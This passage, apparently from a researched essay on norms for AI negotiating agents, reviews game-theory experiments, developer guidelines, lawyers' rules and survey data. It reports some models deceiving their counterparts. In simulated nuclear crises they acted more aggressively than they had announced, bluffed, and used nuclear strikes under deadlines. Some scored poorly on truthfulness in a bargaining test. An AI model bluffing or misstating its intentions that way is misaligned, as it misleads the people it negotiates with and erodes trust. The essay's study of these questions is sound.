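| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This halves the differences between outcomes, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Neither player does worse in any row and at least one does better, so they don't have to agree on who would have won or on what is fair. In experiments with randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between the players made such improvements possible much more often.

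The argument assumes that players treat the new game exactly like the old one. Language models often behave differently when only the description of a game changes, so this assumption needs testing. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, also warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that make such agreements impossible.

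*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. Its 101 scenarios each include an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. A successful method would make the model give in to both threats equally often.

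Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on examples made its responses to threats to burn money most similar to its responses to ordinary threats. A three-step method did almost as well and had the fewest side effects. The model checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten scenario in a fresh conversation. Because it saw only the rewritten version there, the surrogate goal could not influence its decision.

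Side effects matter because an agent might start protecting money from fire when nobody is making a threat. In such situations, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with more than 10 for the simple prompt when the models answered without reasoning first. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats and gave usable results for only 55 of the scenarios. The other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old. The experiment also had no real threatener, so it doesn't show whether one would believe the surrogate goal was real and switch its threat.

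### When models threaten, bluff and give in

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

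The models made 285 explicit conditional threats. Opponents reduced their aggression on the next turn after 27 per cent of these threats, though some might have done so anyway. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, but their success rates were similar, at 27 and 29 per cent. GPT-5.2 often failed to follow through, and its opponents learned to discount what it said.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on 72 to 75 per cent of turns, compared with 50 per cent for Gemini. Claude was mostly reliable when the stakes were low, but 70 per cent of the time at middle levels of escalation it acted more aggressively than it had announced. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a deliberate tool, an idea that Schelling also discussed, but opponents trusted it less and it won the fewest games.

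GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons in the open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a negotiating agent that seems mild in open-ended tests might act differently in the last hour before a contract expires.

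None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The setting probably contributed, since they were playing rival leaders in a contest that only one side could win. In trade, both sides can gain from a deal, so a small concession does much less harm. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) also notes that Payne's simulations were all in English, and asks whether other languages might encourage more restraint.

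Models can behave very differently when the threat comes from a stranger in a short story. In preliminary tests for the surrogate goal experiment, some models never seemed to give in. Even strong models were often as likely to give in to a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as to a real one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest this is because people who make strange threats in a model's training text usually have some reason to think the threats will work. They had to add instructions to the prompt to get varied responses to real threats and to discourage the models from giving in to pointless ones. An agent that pays to prevent harmless acts would be very easy to exploit, although newer models may no longer do this.

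Instructions also affect how often talks fail. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had AI assistants negotiate meeting times and told some of them to coerce the other side. Failed talks largely cancelled out the coercive assistants' gains. Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, ran 1,080 negotiations over road space between copies of Gemma 3 12B. Pairs generally agreed less often when both were told to be aggressive than when at least one was told to be fair.

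In all 330 failed road-space talks, one side at some point pressured or dismissed the other, and the other responded by demanding more. The same happened in only 2.7 per cent of successful talks. Rising demands make agreement harder by definition, so this pattern doesn't prove that harsh words caused the failures. The agents' private notes and public messages expressed the same attitude only 44.5 per cent of the time, but their private and public demands were often identical. Another agent would therefore learn more from their demands than from their tone.

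### What human refusals reveal about threats

Students in ultimatum game experiments reject an offer of 20 out of 100 about half the time, although nothing binds them to do so. Their implied threat to reject low offers is therefore credible without a contract, but it is less credible when more money is at stake.

The experiments provide much less evidence about whether people give in to threats. A responder who refuses a low offer gets nothing, whereas a shop that refuses to pay may lose $100 it already has. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts that the shop will always pay once the firm has committed to its threat. Paying leaves the shop $80 behind the firm, with a utility of −40 − 80α, where α measures how much the shop dislikes being behind. Refusing leaves it $90 behind, with a utility of −100 − 90α. Paying is better for every α, and its advantage grows with α.

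A person who refused to pay would therefore need another motive, such as punishing the firm, protecting their standing or discouraging future threats. Refusals in ultimatum games don't show how strong these motives would be against a threat of real harm. They also don't show who would make the first threat, since responders only react to proposers' offers.

The results for AI models also suggest that a firm that has seen its agent accept low offers can't assume the agent will give in to threats, or that it won't make any. GPT-5.1 accepted every low offer in Ferraz and colleagues' ultimatum game, while GPT-5.2 conceded nothing in Payne's crises. The versions, roles and prompts all differed, so we can't tell what caused the difference in behavior.

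## Where will shared norms among AI negotiators come from?

An AI agent can refuse low offers on its own, but this becomes a norm only if other negotiators expect it. Such shared expectations could come from developers' written rules, the duties of human representatives, what users will tolerate, or AI agents' dealings with one another. Developers have so far written much more about honesty than about how to divide a surplus.

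### What developers have written down

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side but not represent that side's interests. It should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but it need not follow their instructions and may become suspicious of them if they turn adversarial.

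This standard of honesty is stricter than the one most people keep. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of the document, rule out even white lies. They want Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", though it may keep information to itself. One reason they give is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

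Suppose Claude is negotiating for a buyer who will pay up to $300 for a bicycle, and the seller asks for the buyer's limit. Claude can decline to answer, or it can offer $230 and point out the worn tyres. It shouldn't claim that $230 is the most the buyer will pay.

An exception covers statements that both sides know are insincere, such as the arguments in a persuasive essay. Two experienced hagglers might treat "I can't go a dollar higher" the same way. But a bluff that both sides recognize does little to change the price, so the exception probably covers few bluffs worth making.

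The constitution may also protect customers who chat with Claude themselves more than customers who send an agent. If a shop uses Claude as its sales agent, a customer who chats with it is a user, and therefore one of Claude's principals. The shop can tell Claude to keep the wholesale cost secret, but not to give the customer false information. A customer who sends an agent instead is not a user of the shop's system. The general rule against deception still applies, but the specific protections for users may not.

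OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these include honesty, which means being truthful about what the model knows and does, and care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms.

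These two values could conflict in a negotiation. Human negotiators often bluff about their limits, so a model that followed their norms might bluff too, while one that put honesty first would not. The revision may not help a model choose between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one and objected that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in hard cases.

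Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargaining test, models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored poorly for truthfulness when they knew more than the other side. The documents are therefore better evidence of what developers want than of how their agents bargain.

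Anthropic's guidance on negotiation also doesn't say what share of a surplus is fair or when Claude should refuse one. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but they accept that rules make sense when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Bargaining is such a case, since an opponent can gain by arguing with an agent whose minimum is open to discussion. But the constitution's absolute rules concern extreme harms, such as weapons capable of mass casualties, so Claude or its principal has to decide the minimum acceptable offer.

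### Advice from law firms

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while respecting a fair outcome. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, according to articles on a Chinese news site (凤凰网, *未来买东西不用自己砍价？*, 2026) and a Swedish one (Colliander, *AI ska förhandla din lön*, 2026).

Unnamed sources also say that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between models, including how often an agent should check with its principal and how suspicious it should be of other agents. Anthropic has also reportedly explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The Chinese and Swedish accounts differ on which source described the questions about checking in and suspicion. Anthropic declined to comment.

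### What lawyers may conceal and may not misstate

Lawyers already have rules for negotiating. Most American states base these rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Rule 4.1, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help it. A misleading half-truth can count as a false statement.

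According to the official comment on the rule, estimates of value and statements about what a client would settle for are not ordinarily statements of material fact under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation". A lawyer whose client will pay $300,000 may therefore say that the client won't go above $230,000, but may not invent a rival offer or deny knowing about a crack in the foundations.

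Claude's written standard is stricter than the lawyers' rule because it also prohibits false claims about the client's limit. Anthropic would have to relax its own standard to adopt that rule.

The rule that lets lawyers bluff about a client's limit also depends on an existing norm, since other lawyers know not to take such statements literally. AI agents have no generally accepted conventions yet, and a person selling a bicycle may not know what to expect from an AI negotiator. A rule for AI agents would first have to settle which of their statements the other side should take literally.

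Several duties of human representatives could be adapted for AI agents.

| Human duty | Version for an AI agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the client's limit confidential | Don't reveal the budget | Some models reveal it when asked |
| Don't misstate material facts | Don't invent defects or rival offers | Training for profit can reward lies |
| Let the client decide whether to settle | Stay within a mandate and ask before exceeding it | Frequent questions defeat the purpose of delegating |
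| Seek the best available price | Compare offers before accepting one | Many models favour the first offer |
| Pass a licensing exam | Pass a test before representing people | No standard exam exists |

The last two duties come from finance. According to Colliander, Anthropic's Project Swap report noted that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass exams. It suggested that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Testing bargaining skill alone would not be enough, because the agents in Project Swap traded well but often didn't know which books their principals preferred.

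Professional discipline is harder to transfer to AI negotiators. A lawyer who lies can lose the right to practise, but a model has no licence or income to lose, so the penalty would have to fall on the developer or on the business using the agent.

Some existing law can hold a business responsible for what its AI agent says. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved an error rather than a bluff, and one small tribunal's decision doesn't settle the law elsewhere. But the same reasoning would make it hard for a shop to disown its agent's false claims.

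The law is less prepared for deals in which both sides use agents. *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, a legal trade press article about Project Deal, concluded that such markets are close and that the legal sector isn't ready for them.

### What people expect of a machine

For *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Paweł Niszczota and Elia Antoniou surveyed 2,658 people in late 2025. To measure shared norms rather than private opinions, they paid a bonus to participants who guessed the most common answer. Ratings were on a four-point scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

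The first experiment, with 1,153 people in the UK, used a dictator game with £10. Some participants judged divisions that a person had made, and others judged the same divisions made by a language model on a person's behalf. Both groups rated an even split as the most appropriate choice. But participants rated every division that gave the recipient £7 or less as less appropriate when the model had made it.

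The gap was largest, at 0.21 points, when the recipient got £4. Neighbouring answers on the scale are two thirds of a point apart, so a gap this size would appear if about three in ten people chose the next answer down. The gap was almost as large, at 0.20 points, for an even split. Disapproval of greed can't explain the gap for an even split, so participants may also have objected to a machine dividing the money at all.

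In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Their ratings did not differ significantly between refusals by a person and refusals by a model acting for a person. They also rated refusing a low offer from a model as no more appropriate than refusing the same offer from a person.

The difference appeared with offers of more than half, which participants found more appropriate to refuse when a model had made them. The gap grew from 0.12 points for an offer of 6 out of 10 to 0.17 for an offer of all 10. The researchers suggest that people think an agent shouldn't be unfair to the person it represents. Participants may also have seen such an offer as a malfunction and thought it wrong to profit from it.

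What people do can differ from what they consider appropriate. In a 2025 experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, responders demanded more when a language model made the offer. Also in 2025, Borthakur and colleagues found that people refused low offers from an AI more often than those from a person. Both results conflict with the 2003 finding by Sanfey and colleagues that people refuse a computer's low offers less often than a person's. People may see a modern AI system as more responsible for its offers than a simple program, but the experiments also differed in design.

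These results give developers some freedom. The American participants objected no more to an agent that refused unfair offers than to a person who did, though they may disapprove of an agent that gives away too much. But people who tolerate refusals may not demand them, and the study didn't measure what people would want from their own agent. In 2016, Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but didn't want to ride in one. People might likewise approve of fair agents in general and choose a ruthless one for themselves.

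Users also have to notice when an agent breaks a norm before they can enforce it. In Project Deal, users rated deals made by weaker and stronger agents as equally fair.

### Conventions that form between models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) showed that models can develop a convention without being told to. They put copies of a model in groups of at least 24 and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a short list, and both scored points if they chose the same one and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds and didn't know they belonged to a group.

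Groups of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each settled on one name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had initially shown no preference for them. A developer who tests one agent alone could therefore miss a bias that appears only when many copies interact. When the researchers added enough agents that always used a different name, the whole group switched to it. The number needed varied greatly between models.

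Agreeing on a name is easier than agreeing on a price, because no agent gains more from one name than another. When a seller prefers $90 and a buyer prefers $60, each has a reason to resist a convention that favors the other. The experiment shows that models can coordinate, but it doesn't show that they would settle on an even split or learn to punish agents that depart from it.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied a game in which a donor could give up some points and the recipient would receive twice as many. Donors learned how the recipient had treated others. After each generation, the higher-scoring half of the 12 agents survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

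Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also give up some of their own score to reduce another's, the Claude groups did even better, while the other two models did not benefit. Groups of the same model sometimes ended with very different scores, so the developer was not the only influence on the results.

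All of these models are several generations old, so their ranking is weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The more lasting lesson is that the same incentives can produce different customs in different models. Neither experiment mixed models from rival developers, though a real market would.

### How one norm could spread, or two could persist

Human norms usually spread as people learn from one another, but a developer can change millions of agents in one update. Suppose sellers propose how to divide $100 with buyers. Once about 29 per cent of buyers refuse less than $30, a seller earns more by offering everyone $30 than by offering everyone $1. If only 10 per cent refuse now, a developer whose agents act for another 25 per cent of buyers could raise the share to 35 per cent with a single update. Sellers who notice will then offer $30 to everyone, including customers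 of other developers.

In Peyton Young's theory, a convention changes when enough errors happen to coincide. A software update can change a convention deliberately, and the next update can undo the change. Gemini's average ultimatum offer rose by 36 percentage points between two versions, so a norm that depends on one company's model may not last as long as a human custom.

Developers might fear that a considerate agent would lose customers to a ruthless one. The Project Swap results suggest that ruthlessness may bring little advantage. Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from Haiku to the stronger Opus model improved results by about six times as much. But the books were ones colleagues had given away, and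 the gap could be wider where more money is at stake.

Different norms can also cause deals to fail even when neither agent is greedy. Suppose an honest agent says its principal can't pay more than $80 for a coat that cost the seller $70. The seller's agent is used to buyers who would pay $20 more than they admit, so it holds out for $90. The talks fail, although any price between $70 and $80 would have helped both sides.

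Rival developers may keep such norms even when everyone would gain from a common one. For example, two companies' agents might follow different conventions, each of which favours the company's own customers. If one company adopts the other's convention, its customers get $40 of every $100 surplus and the other company's get $60. If neither changes, some talks fail and the rest end in an even split on average. Each company's customers then average more than $40 as long as over 80 per cent of talks succeed. At 85 per cent, they average $42.50, so neither company wants to be the one that changes, even though $15 of every $100 is lost.

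The way developers build new models could make these differences last. A company that trains its next model on transcripts from the current one passes on the current model's bargaining habits. A company whose agents deal mostly with copies of themselves has little reason to notice that its convention is unusual. A marketplace that serves several developers' agents could reduce the problem by publishing one rule for everyone on questions such as whether a stated limit is binding, though buyers and sellers may want different rules.
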